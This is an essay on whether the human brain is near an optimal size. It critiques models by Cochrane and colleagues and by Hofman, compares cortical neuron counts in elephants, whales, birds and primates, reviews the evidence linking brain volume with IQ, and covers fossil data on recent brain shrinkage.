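Simulations suggest that individual neurons could carry more information if energy were unlimited. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, larger model cells carried more information but were less energy-efficient. At 50 spikes per second, a cell 8 micrometres across carried 3.5 bits per spike, compared with 1.5 for a cell 2 micrometres across. The larger cell has 16 times the membrane area, and energy use in the model rose roughly with area, so each bit would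 require about seven times as much energy. Unlimited energy might make the larger cell worthwhile, but it also takes up 64 times the volume.

Adding ion channels helped even less. The information rate peaked at a higher channel density than energy efficiency did, but above the lowest densities, extra channels used more energy and barely changed the information rate.

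## Calculations of the best brain size

Space, delay, energy and blood supply all make a larger brain harder to run, but none of them by itself gives a size at which further growth would do more harm than good. Researchers have used three models to estimate that size. Two put it at about twice the volume of a human brain, and the third at about two and a half times. Cochrane's group and Hofman nevertheless conclude that humans are close to the limit.

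### Comparing memories against the clock

In 1995, Cochrane and colleagues treated the brain as a control system that compares the present situation with memories of past ones and then acts. They defined intelligence as how much memory a brain can search per unit of time, combined with the rate at which the senses supply information, but they left the senses out of their calculation. They deliberately did not count how well the brain chooses among the memories it finds.

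In the model, each synapse stores one memory. Suppose there are M synapses, each linked to I others. A signal reaches I synapses in one step and I² in two, so the number of steps needed to reach all of them is

P = log M / log I

Each path joins two synapses, so the number of paths is

N = I × M / 2

More links reduce the number of steps, each of which takes about 2 milliseconds, but they also add paths, which take up space. In the model, the brain's volume is proportional to N, so the time a signal takes to cross it is proportional to N^(1/3).

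Cochrane and colleagues calculated three cases for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses and signals that travel at 10 metres per second. The table compares the diameters they reported with those calculated from their formula, starting from the normal brain.

| Brain | Links per synapse | Steps | Diameter they print | Diameter by the formula | Total time by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 18 ms |
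| Binary | 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 101 ms |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s |

The fully connected brain has 10¹¹ times as many paths as the normal one. The cube root of 10¹¹ is about 4,600, so the diameter should be 460 metres rather than 100. Neither this mistake nor the one for the binary brain changes the conclusion. Both brains are far slower than the normal one whichever diameters are used, the binary brain because of its 50 steps and the fully connected brain because of its size.

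Cochrane and colleagues then varied the number of links from 2 to 100,000 and the speed of the axons from 1 to 400 metres per second. They found a broad plateau of good designs. The human brain processed 20 to 30 per cent less per unit of time than the best design, which had about twice the volume.

### Which of the errors matter

In the normal brain, the synapses and the crossing each take roughly 10 milliseconds, and Cochrane and colleagues took this match as a sign that the design was close to the best possible. But the total time is not shortest when the two are equal. If the number of steps is not rounded, 10,000 links give 7.5 milliseconds at the synapses and 10 in transit, a total of 17.5. With 1,000 links, the synapses take 10 milliseconds and the crossing 4.6, a total of 14.6, and the brain would be less than 5 centimetres across. If the number of synapses and the speed of the axons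 stay fixed, the formulas give the shortest total time for a brain much smaller than ours.

The match also depends on treating each synapse as if it had 10,000 links of its own, when 10,000 is roughly the number of synapses on a whole neuron. If the elements are the paper's 10¹¹ neurons instead, a signal needs fewer than three steps and spends only 5.5 milliseconds at synapses. The paper also claims a match with the width of a spike, which it puts at about 10 milliseconds. A spike lasts closer to 1 millisecond. A signal at 10 metres per second travels 1 centimetre in that time, so a brain built to match it would be only about 1 centimetre across.

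Since the formulas for links favour a small brain, the advantage of a larger one must come from faster axons. Cochrane and colleagues reasoned that axons with four times the volume carry signals twice as fast. The brain's radius grows by the cube root of four, or 1.59, so signals take about 21 per cent less time to cross it. Their estimate leaves out the extra length fibres need to span the larger brain, which makes the brain larger still. In Wen and Chklovskii's calculation, which includes this extra length, the gain from widening long myelinated fibres disappears.

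Their mistake about blood vessels biases the result in the opposite direction. They double the vessels' share of the brain each time its volume doubles, when the share should double each time its radius doubles. They therefore have vessels filling more than half of a brain eight times as large as ours, and conclude that it would perform 12 per cent worse. With the correct share, 14 per cent, and their own assumption about axon speed, it would perform about 30 per cent better. The mistake therefore produces the only fall in performance that the paper works out step by step.

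The most serious problem is that the three cases hold the number of synapses constant. The paper counts a brain as more intelligent if it compares more memories, so an obvious use for a larger brain is to store more of them. If a brain has eight times as many synapses and each keeps its 10,000 links, the formulas give it twice the diameter and a search time of 28 milliseconds instead of 17.5. It searches eight times as many memories in that time, which is about five times as many per second, or nearly four times as many if the fibres have to lengthen with the brain. Adding synapses in this way has no optimum, at least until blood vessels crowd out the tissue, so the paper's definition of intelligence does not imply a maximum at twice the present volume.

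The paper also states its conclusion in several incompatible ways. Its summary gives a maximum diameter of "around 10-20cm". A sphere 10 centimetres across holds about half a litre and one 20 centimetres across holds 4.2 litres, which is a range from little more than a third of the human brain's volume to three times its volume. The closing section puts humans within 10 to 20 per cent of the absolute maximum, without explaining why the gap was 20 to 30 per cent earlier in the paper. It also repeats the myth that people use less than 10 per cent of their mental capacity, but the calculation does not depend on it.

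The work of Cochrane and colleagues still supports the claim that greatly improving the brain would be hard. They argue that a tenfold improvement would need faster axons, faster synapses, shorter spikes and better cooling, all at once. That is reasonable for a brain with a fixed number of synapses, but it still allows for a brain several times better than ours.

### The shrinking remainder

The Dutch neuroscientist Michel Hofman reached a similar conclusion from anatomy and argued in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001) that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". His 2014 review, *Evolution of the human brain*, repeats that sentence almost word for word, but its abstract puts the maximum brain volume at two to three times that of a modern human.

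Hofman started from the way the cortex grows in monkeys, apes and humans. Its grey matter grows almost in step with the brain (a power of 0.985) and its white matter grows faster (1.241). Whatever is left over is the subcortical volume, which includes the cerebellum, the brain stem and the diencephalon, a group of structures deep in the brain. If V is the volume of the whole brain in cubic centimetres, the remainder is

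S = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

The published results imply that a is about 0.503 and b is about 0.063. The table, calculated with these values, shows what happens as the brain grows.

| Whole brain (cm³) | Grey matter of the cortex | White matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 632 | 505 | 263 |
| 2,800 | 1,250 | 1,195 | 355 |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 |
| 5,000 | 2,213 | 2,453 | 333 |
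| 7,000 | 3,083 | 3,725 | 192 |
| 8,750 | 3,841 | 4,913 | about 0 |

The volume left over after the cortex and its wiring peaks at a brain size of 3,575 cubic centimetres and falls to zero near 8,750. Hofman took the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity. He reasoned that the cortex works together with the structures below it, so a brain in which those structures are shrinking may become worse at integrating information even though its cortex is still gaining neurons.

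That step is an interpretation, because no quantity in the formula measures performance. Between 3,575 and 5,000 cubic centimetres, the remainder falls by 9 per cent while the grey matter of the cortex grows by 39 per cent. The brain would get worse over that range only if the loss outweighed the gain, and Hofman gives no calculation showing that it does.

The caption to his graph adds that modern humans are "at about two-third of that maximum". The graph plots subcortical volume as a percentage of its peak of 366 cubic centimetres. Two-thirds of that is 244 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of tissue in a human brain outside the cortex and its white matter. The caption reads as if people had two-thirds of the greatest possible intelligence, because the phrase comes straight after a sentence about the brain's processing power.

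The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers. Hofman's power for white matter has a margin of error of 0.020. Changing the power by that much while keeping human proportions fixed moves the peak to about 3,100 or 4,200 cubic centimetres. The lower growth rate in *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, where white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.18, moves it to around 9,000. That study's confidence interval also includes Hofman's rate, so we cannot tell from measurements of living primates which peak is right.

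These calculations cannot settle whether a best brain size exists. The preprint *How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum* (de Lussanet, 2015) proposes a rule in which white matter's share of the cerebrum rises quickly in small brains but levels off at half. The rule fits the mammals in Zhang and Sejnowski's data about as well as their power law does. Under this rule, the volume of white matter never exceeds that of grey matter. If grey matter stays at about 45 per cent of the whole brain, as in the table, at least a tenth is always left for everything else, and the volume of that remainder keeps growing with the brain. The two rules give similar results over the range of living brains, but beyond that range they give opposite answers about whether there is a best size.

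Hofman's extrapolation also conflicts with another pattern he reports in *Evolution of the human brain*, that the cerebellum takes up about 10 to 15 per cent of the brain's mass across groups of mammals. In a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres, all the subcortical structures together, including the cerebellum, would take up only 10 per cent. In primates with brains that large, either the cerebellum or the cortex would have to depart from its usual pattern.

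Other mammals have brains this large. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009) gives 5 kilograms as the mass of the largest mammalian brain, well past the peak, and other figures are higher. A sperm whale's brain of 9 kilograms is about the size at which Hofman's remainder disappears, but sperm whales still have a brain stem and a cerebellum. They are not primates, so they do not refute a rule for primates, but they show that a mammal can grow a brain of this size with different proportions.

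### Folds that pinch shut

An older estimate comes from the shape of the cortex. In 1984, Prothero and Sundsten pointed out that every fibre running to or from a gyrus, one of the ridges on the brain's surface, has to pass through the opening at its base, which they called the gyral window. A brain can fit in more cortex by having more and narrower ridges, but this also makes the windows narrower.

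Suppose the cortex is 3 millimetres thick. A ridge 10 millimetres wide has cortex on both sides, which leaves a window of 4 millimetres. A stretch of brain 120 millimetres long has room for 12 such ridges, with 48 millimetres of window in total. If the ridges are 8 millimetres wide, 15 of them fit, but their windows add up to only 30 millimetres. At 6 millimetres the two sheets of cortex meet in the middle, and no fibre can get in or out.

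In the model, the total window area first increases with brain size because there are more ridges, then decreases because the ridges are too narrow. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the turning point as 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex would still gain surface but have less room for its connecting fibres, so its parts would be less well integrated and slower to respond.

De Lussanet objects that the model treats the cerebrum as a cube of white matter covered with identical ridges, separated by grooves of equal depth. Such ridges would eventually have no room for white matter. But neighbouring grooves in a real brain differ greatly in depth, so a wide bundle of fibres can enter a large fold and branch into the smaller ones. He therefore thinks the limit is unlikely to be a real problem for the cerebrum.

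The model also depends on ridges (gyri) becoming narrower as brains grow, but they may not. *Correlation between Gyral Size, Brain Size, and Head Impact Risk* (2022) argues that the size of gyri is not strongly correlated with brain size in mammals. If large brains have more ridges of about the same width, the windows stay open and their total area keeps increasing.

A later account of folding treats the cortex more like a crumpled sheet. Medical Xpress (2015) reproduced the abstract of a paper in Science which found that folding depends on the surface area of the cortex multiplied by the square root of its thickness. The relation holds for both smooth and folded brains, and the physical model behind it also explains how crumpled paper balls fold. Unlike Prothero and Sundsten's model, it does not assume identical ridges, but it cannot rule out their limit because it does not cover the windows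 under the folds.

### Holding the design constant

The estimates of 2,800 and 3,575 cubic centimetres, and the doubling that Cochrane and colleagues calculated, are peaks in three different quantities: the area of openings under the folds, the volume of tissue below the cortex and the rate of searching memory. They therefore support each other less than they appear to. None of the three is a measured ability, and a brain could pass any one of these peaks without reaching the others. Hofman cites the figure of 20 to 30 per cent from the 1995 result in support of his own view, without testing it or mentioning the errors behind it.

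The two anatomical models also extend trends far beyond the animals that supply the data. Humans have the largest brains of any living primate, and Hofman's peak is two and a half times the size of a human brain. No living primate has a brain between those two sizes, so there is no data to show whether the trends continue.

Hofman says his limit assumes a "constant design". He accepts that new structures might evolve or that existing areas might become more specialised, but he sees no path of gradual improvement within the present body plan. However, the brain's wiring already changes with size. In the 14 primate species compared in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, larger brains had sparser long-range connections, more tightly clustered local networks and greater differences between the connections of the two hemispheres. A primate with a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain would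 probably differ from humans in the same ways, and those changes would affect how much white matter it needed.

Jan Karbowski's model in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* considers three possible goals for a growing brain: adding cortical areas as fast as possible, keeping each area connected to the same share of the others, and keeping signals between areas from taking longer to travel. To achieve all three, white matter would have to grow with the cube of the number of areas, which would soon make the brain unmanageably large.

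According to *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, real brains compromise as they get larger, with slightly longer delays, slightly lower connectivity and a number of areas that rises more slowly than it could. The paper describes this as a sacrifice of some of the brain's theoretical computing power. The compromise can shift further as the brain grows, so returns diminish, but there is no particular size at which they must turn negative.

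Even if the estimates are right, the human brain could still grow to between two and two and a half times its present volume before anything began to decline. At Hofman's peak, the cortex would have two and a half times as much grey matter as ours. If its neurons were packed as densely as ours, it would hold about 40 billion of them, compared with our 16 billion.

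## Whether more neurons make a more intelligent animal

Comparisons between species and between people both suggest that having more cortical neurons increases intelligence, so a brain with 40 billion of them might be cleverer than ours. But the link is weaker than arguments about brain size usually assume.

### Number and speed

Brain weight is a poor measure of an animal's intelligence. As Mahon notes, gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams but behave very differently. Dividing by body weight doesn't help, because the brain makes up about 2 per cent of a human's weight and as much as 10 per cent of a shrew's. Another measure, the encephalization quotient, compares an animal's brain with the size expected for a mammal of its weight. Humans score highest, at 6 to 7. But capuchin monkeys, at 2.4 to 4.8, mostly score higher than gorillas and chimpanzees, at 1.5 to 3, although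 most researchers consider the apes more capable.

Roth and Dicke (2005), in *Evolution of the brain and intelligence*, argued that the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed at which axons carry signals match intelligence better than other factors do. More neurons can handle more information at once, and faster axons let them finish sooner. They estimated that humans have only slightly more cortical neurons than whales and elephants, so they attributed much of the human advantage to speed. Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, added the density of neurons and the distance between them. By this account, whales and elephants process less information than apes because their neurons are sparse and their axons slow.

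Their evidence is that certain brain traits match a ranking of species, and the ranking rests on judgements about behaviour. With so few groups of animals and four traits to combine, more than one combination could put the groups in the expected order. The traits also tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

Comparing only primates avoids some of these problems, because their brains share the same basic organization. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012) reports that intelligence in primates correlates best with the number of cortical neurons and synapses, together with processing speed. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence that neuron numbers make an outstanding contribution to intelligence "ambiguous" even in primates, the group researchers have studied most.

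### What the elephant count changed

Animals with brains larger than ours are an obvious test of whether the number of neurons matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports neuron counts for the brain of one adult male African elephant, made with the isotropic fractionator, a method that counts nuclei in liquefied tissue. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a human cortex, although it weighed more than twice as much.

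The result fits the idea that cortical neurons matter most, but Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that intelligence follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants would be far more intelligent than humans. After the count, the group defended the narrower claim about the cortex alone. They suggested that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve the trunk or communication by very low-pitched sound. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and the elephant has 45, so a special function is plausible, but nobody has shown what those neurons do.

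### Why whale counts disagree

Estimates of the number of neurons in whales differ so much that they support opposite conclusions. The table lists the main figures for the cortex, with humans and chimpanzees for comparison.

| Animal | Cortical neurons | How researchers got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion | Nuclei counted in liquefied tissue, four brains |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion | Nuclei counted in liquefied tissue |
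| African elephant | 5.6 billion | Nuclei counted in liquefied tissue, one brain |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion | Nuclei counted in liquefied tissue, half of one brain |
| Minke whale | 12.8 billion | Cells counted in thin slices |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 billion | Cells counted in thin slices, ten brains |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 3.0 billion | Predicted from brain weight |
| Killer whale | about 43 billion | Density in a few areas multiplied by volume |
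| Killer whale | 4.7 billion | Predicted from brain weight |

The low predictions come from a rule for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* tested that rule by dividing the cortex of the right half of the brain into 148 blocks and counting the neurons in each. Doubling the total to cover both halves gave 3.2 billion neurons, close to the 2.9 billion the rule predicted.

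Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, obtained the highest count from slices. They cut small bars of cortex from one hemisphere of each of ten pilot whale brains and sliced them. They counted the neurons inside small frames placed at random on the slices, and multiplied the resulting density by the volume of the cortex. The average, 37.2 billion neurons, is about twice the human number, and they concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are more intelligent than whales.

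The minke whale researchers blame such high figures on counting too few cells. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale. The older minke whale figure was based on 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000, and on at most 215 counted neurons per brain.

This explanation is probably incomplete, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but not systematically too high. If neurons are spread fairly evenly and the frames fall at random, a count of 198 has a chance error of about 7 per cent. All ten pilot whales had estimates between 29 and 46 billion. If their neurons had been as sparse as those counted with the fractionator in the minke whale, the same frames would have contained about 16 neurons per animal instead of 198. Chance is very unlikely to produce that difference in all ten animals.

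One of the methods therefore probably has a consistent error. People counting cells in slices may mistake other cells for neurons, for example, or the antibody used in the fractionator may fail to mark some whale neurons. The minke whale researchers argue that their count is sound because they found about as many non-neuronal cells as the older study. But their total of 133 billion non-neuronal cells includes the white matter, and only 47 billion were in the grey matter. The older study reported 98 billion glia in the neocortex. If that figure covers only grey matter, as the pilot whale figure from the same laboratory does, the two methods also give different counts of glia.

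The killer whale figure is also weak because it uses a simple average of neuron density across six cortical layers, although the outermost layer is thick and contains almost no neurons. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre and a brain of 6,215 grams that is 44 per cent cortical grey matter, which together give about 43 billion neurons. If the outermost layer made up a third of the cortex and the densest layer a tenth, with the other four equally thick, the total would fall to about 33 billion. That is still seven times the prediction, so the averaging cannot explain most of the disagreement.

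If the fractionator counts are right, humans have far more cortical neurons than any other animal counted so far, and great apes have more than elephants and whales. That order fits the view that intelligence depends mainly on the number of cortical neurons. But if the slice counts are right, some dolphins have at least twice as many cortical neurons as humans and show no clear sign of greater intelligence.

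Whales are a poor test of what more human neurons would do, because their neurons differ from ours. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter dendrites and fewer spines than those in a giraffe's, so each probably combines fewer inputs. All of them also contain a protein that may help cells produce heat, compared with only about 35 per cent of cortical neurons in hoofed mammals. A whale with many neurons could therefore be using some of their energy to keep its brain warm in cold water.

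### Crows, parrots and apes

Some birds are intelligent despite having very small brains. The brains of crows and their relatives weigh about 6 to 15 grams, but they hold many more neurons than their size suggests.

Researchers have used the same task to test self-control in birds and apes. As *Bird brains* describes it, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The researchers then replace the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food and must resist reaching straight for it and hitting the tube's wall. An earlier study had tested 36 species, 23 of them primates. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues added ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws.

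Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large. Jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large. Among the birds, however, species with larger brains did better.

Ravens are closer to chimpanzees in neuron count than in brain mass, but they still have fewer neurons. Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex. A chimpanzee has five or six times as many in its cortex. If the number of neurons determined performance on this task, the chimpanzees should have done better.

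Animals with more neurons than the ravens may have had no chance to outscore them, because the ravens made no mistakes. The task also measures things other than self-control. Four of the bird species, none of them in the crow family, improved during the test, which suggests that they were still getting used to transparent objects.

Tests of planning are harder to pass, and their results are harder to interpret. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a particular tool. They then took the box away and offered the birds a choice of objects. The ravens usually picked the tool and kept it until the box came back, which in some trials was the next day, and they did about as well as apes had in similar tests. But the ravens had already got food by using the tool, so they may have chosen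 it out of habit. In 2018 Johan Lind showed that a computer model with no ability to imagine the future could reproduce results like these by learning which objects lead to rewards. His objection also applies to the apes' results.

A wider range of tasks gives a better idea of general ability. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for primates. The tests covered quantities, cause and effect, learning from others and communication. The ravens scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them, though they had more trouble with spatial tasks. Eight hand-raised birds may not represent ravens in general.

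Performance on many tests also depends on an animal's body and way of life. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, point out that ferrets do not use their paws for complex handling, so a ferret could fail a tool test because of its anatomy rather than its brain. If general intelligence means success in a wide range of environments, even a large set of laboratory tasks covers few of them, and researchers usually choose tasks that interest humans.

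Clever birds have other unusual features besides their number of neurons. In *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018) measured a small relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum in many kinds of bird. Relative to the rest of the brain, it was much larger in parrots than in other birds. Primates also have a stronger connection between these two regions, but it runs through a different relay. Some of parrots' abilities may therefore come from how their brains are wired, although the study did not test what the relay contributes.

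The bird tests show that a brain of about 15 grams can solve several kinds of problem that apes solve. They rule out brain volume as the limit on those abilities. They do not show that a raven is generally as intelligent as a chimpanzee, or that a chimpanzee gains nothing from its extra neurons.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids having to design a test that is fair to both a whale and a crow, and human brains share the same basic plan. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used brain scans and a short reasoning test to study 13,608 British adults. After allowing for sex, age, height and social background, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test score, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Jakob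 Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. By these figures, brain volume accounts for about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. At a correlation of 0.24, the person with the larger brain in a randomly chosen pair would have the higher score about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if size were irrelevant.

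A link this weak helps explain why experts describe it differently. Mahon writes that differences in brain size among living humans do not appear to matter, since people of similar ability can have brains of very different sizes. A correlation of 0.24 allows many such cases, but they do not rule out an average difference in ability between people with larger and smaller brains.

Volume is also only a rough guide to the number of neurons. Counts by Lent's team showed that a smaller brain can have more neurons than a larger one. Counting neurons requires liquefying or slicing the brain, which researchers cannot do to living people, so nobody knows how strongly IQ scores correlate with neuron number. The correlation could be stronger than the one for volume if neurons are what matters, or weaker if large brains help for some other reason.

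### Larger neurons and sparser tissue

Studies of individual cells suggest that the size and shape of neurons matter as well as their number. Goriounova and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, examined living tissue removed from the temporal cortex during brain surgery on patients who had also taken IQ tests. Patients with higher scores tended to have pyramidal neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, and the voltage in these neurons rose faster at the start of each spike.

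Neurons in a working brain receive inputs constantly, and spikes that rise quickly may help them follow rapid changes in those inputs and pass on more of the information. Long dendrites have room for more synapses. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* adds that their outer branches may each process inputs separately, so that one large neuron does some of the work of several small ones.

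The sample was small, however. In the published peer review of *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, reviewers asked how many of the 72 traced neurons came from each patient. This matters because ten neurons from one person give little more information about intelligence than two. The patients also needed brain surgery, so they may not represent healthy people. According to a commentary on the study, *What single neurons can tell us*, features of single neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ.

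In a second study, *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences* (2018), Genç, Fraenz and colleagues scanned 259 healthy volunteers with a method that tracks how water moves through the brain. Membranes obstruct the water, so its movement gives an estimate of how much of the grey matter consists of dendrites and axons and how widely they branch. People with higher scores on a reasoning test tended to have larger brains but sparser, less branched dendrites and axons. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group, from the Human Connectome Project, who had taken a different test.

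In a statement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Genç concluded that intelligent brains have "lean, yet efficient" connections. Sparse fibres fit that description, but the scans did not measure efficiency. They also average over a huge number of cells. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that the effects differed markedly between men and women.

One study links intelligence with larger dendrites and the other with sparser ones, but the findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Goriounova's group traced the branches of single cells, while Genç's group estimated how much of the tissue such branches fill. Long dendrites could still fill less of the tissue if the neurons were further apart. Nobody has measured both in the same people, so this explanation remains a guess.

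Both results suggest that denser tissue is not always better. Squeezing more neurons into the same volume would leave less room for each one's dendrites, and the surgical samples suggest that this could make the neurons slower and less capable. The scans suggest that filling the tissue with more branches may not help either. Crows are intelligent and have small, densely packed neurons, so large dendrites cannot be essential to every kind of intelligent brain. But replacing a human brain's neurons with a crow's would change more than the number of neurons.

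### Shorter paths between brain areas

The brain's long-distance connections may also affect intelligence. Martijn van den Heuvel's 2009 study, which Fox cited, used scans of brain activity to work out how many steps separated each pair of brain areas. People with shorter paths tended to have higher IQs, but the study had only 19 participants. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, most studies of that size would miss it, and the few that found it would overstate it more than twofold.

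In 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues used the same kind of scan on a much larger group, about 1,100 people from the Human Connectome Project. They found no relation between any of their measures of intelligence and the overall efficiency of a person's brain network, which depends mainly on the length of its paths.

*Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (2009) used scans of nerve fibres instead of brain activity. People with higher IQs had shorter paths, but they also had more links between areas. Adding links to any network shortens its paths, so the finding may reflect the amount of wiring rather than a more efficient layout. The finding also does not contradict Kruschwitz and colleagues, because two areas can be active together without a direct fibre between them.

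### Looking for a plateau

These correlations do not show whether the benefit of extra neurons shrinks or stops at some point. A correlation describes the average trend across a group, so it can stay positive even if the benefit disappears among the largest brains. To find out, researchers would have to compare the largest brains separately, but any sample contains few of them. Ordinary tests can also create a false plateau if they have too few hard questions to tell the best performers apart. Genç and colleagues used a test designed to avoid this problem, but they were not looking for a plateau.

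In any case, human brains vary too little in size to test the size models, in which the turning point comes at two to two and a half times the average. According to Mahon, human brains range from about 1,100 to 1,800 grams, so the largest are only about 30 per cent heavier than average. Even if intelligence rose in a perfectly straight line with brain size up to 1,800 grams, that would be little evidence about a brain of 2,800 grams.

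Breeding experiments could test more directly whether extra neurons improve performance, but the first results are mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites evidence for a benefit in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. Both animals have far fewer neurons than humans, so even if guppies kept improving with more neurons, the benefit could still level off in people.

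No known animal has more cortical neurons than humans, except possibly whales and dolphins, whose counts are disputed and whose neurons differ from ours. The evidence suggests that additional neurons help, and that speed, wiring and cell shape also matter. It does not show a level at which more neurons stop helping, but it could not show one far above the human range.

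## Whether evolution stopped at a physical limit

Three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, according to Mahon. Ours are about three times as large, but they seem to have stopped growing. If larger brains made our ancestors more intelligent and helped them survive, something must have ended the growth. It could have been a physical limit, the dangers of birth, or the demands of a longer childhood. Extra intelligence may also have stopped leading to more surviving children.

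### Brain size over the last 300,000 years

The University of Oxford's *Study shows brains grew faster as humans evolved* describes an analysis of fossils from the past 7 million years. The analysis found that brains grew gradually within each ancient human species, and fastest in modern humans, Neanderthals and other recent relatives. Some late species still had small brains, such as *Homo floresiensis*, which made sophisticated tools on an Indonesian island between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and for which Mahon gives a brain volume of about 430 cubic centimetres.

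*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and researchers disagree about what has happened to its brain since. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected the volumes of 985 skulls from the past 10 million years. They used change-point analysis, which fits a series of straight lines to the data and estimates when the slope changes. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago, and brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. At the fitted rate, they have lost about 11 per cent of their volume since then.

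Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that only 23 of the skulls were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, the period that mattered most. More than half of the skulls, 578, came from two sources and were all assigned an age of 100 years. To keep these from dominating the result, Villmoare and Grabowski replaced the modern human skulls from each century with their average. They found no change point in the past 300,000 years or in the past 30,000, and concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable".

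Their averaging turns the 578 recent skulls into a single data point, which counts no more than a century with one fossil. A recent fall would affect only a few points, so a statistical test could easily miss it. The published results may also contain a copying error, since the slopes for the two periods have the same margin of error and the same p-value.

DeSilva's group replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) with a revised set of skulls and a simpler comparison. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres and showed no trend over time. Recent skulls averaged 1,304, or 1,349 in a larger collection of 5,288. The group also cites the anthropologist Maciej Henneberg, who measured about 14,000 skulls and found a decrease of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, mostly in the past 3,000 years.

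This comparison doesn't depend on how the skulls are spread over time, but it is only reliable if the fossils are a fair sample. The anthropologist John Hawks told Live Science, in *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, that collections of brain sizes tend to include too many men of European ancestry. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024), a study of brain scans from a town in Massachusetts, found that men had about 155 millilitres more space than women in the main part of the skull. If three-quarters of the fossils were male but only half of the recent skulls were, this would create an apparent fall of about 40 millilitres, which is too little to explain the whole difference. Brains therefore probably did shrink, but the date is less certain, and earlier researchers had put the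 start of the decline at 10,000 or even 35,000 years ago.

If human brains have shrunk recently, it would be harder to argue that evolution stopped enlarging them because of a physical limit. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and 1,567 for ten late Neanderthals. People with brains more than a tenth larger than today's average could evidently live and reproduce.

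Brain size has also risen again, probably too quickly for genetic evolution to be the cause. In the Framingham study, people born in the 1970s had 6.6 per cent more space in the skull than people born in the 1930s, or about 6 per cent more after allowing for height. DeCarli and colleagues attribute the increase to better conditions early in life. However, cortical grey matter volume rose by only about 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so the larger skulls may not contain more neurons.

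### Why growth can stop below the limit

Natural selection favours a larger brain only if it leads to more surviving descendants. Suppose that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain results in 12 more surviving children per 100 parents, through better hunting or fewer accidents, and that a second, third and fourth increase of the same size add 8, 5 and 3 children. If each increase also results in 5 fewer surviving children because of hunger and difficult births, selection favours the first two increases. The third makes no difference, and selection acts against the fourth even though it would make people more intelligent.

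If B(v) is the reproductive benefit of a brain of volume v and C(v) is its cost, growth stops where

B′(v) = C′(v)

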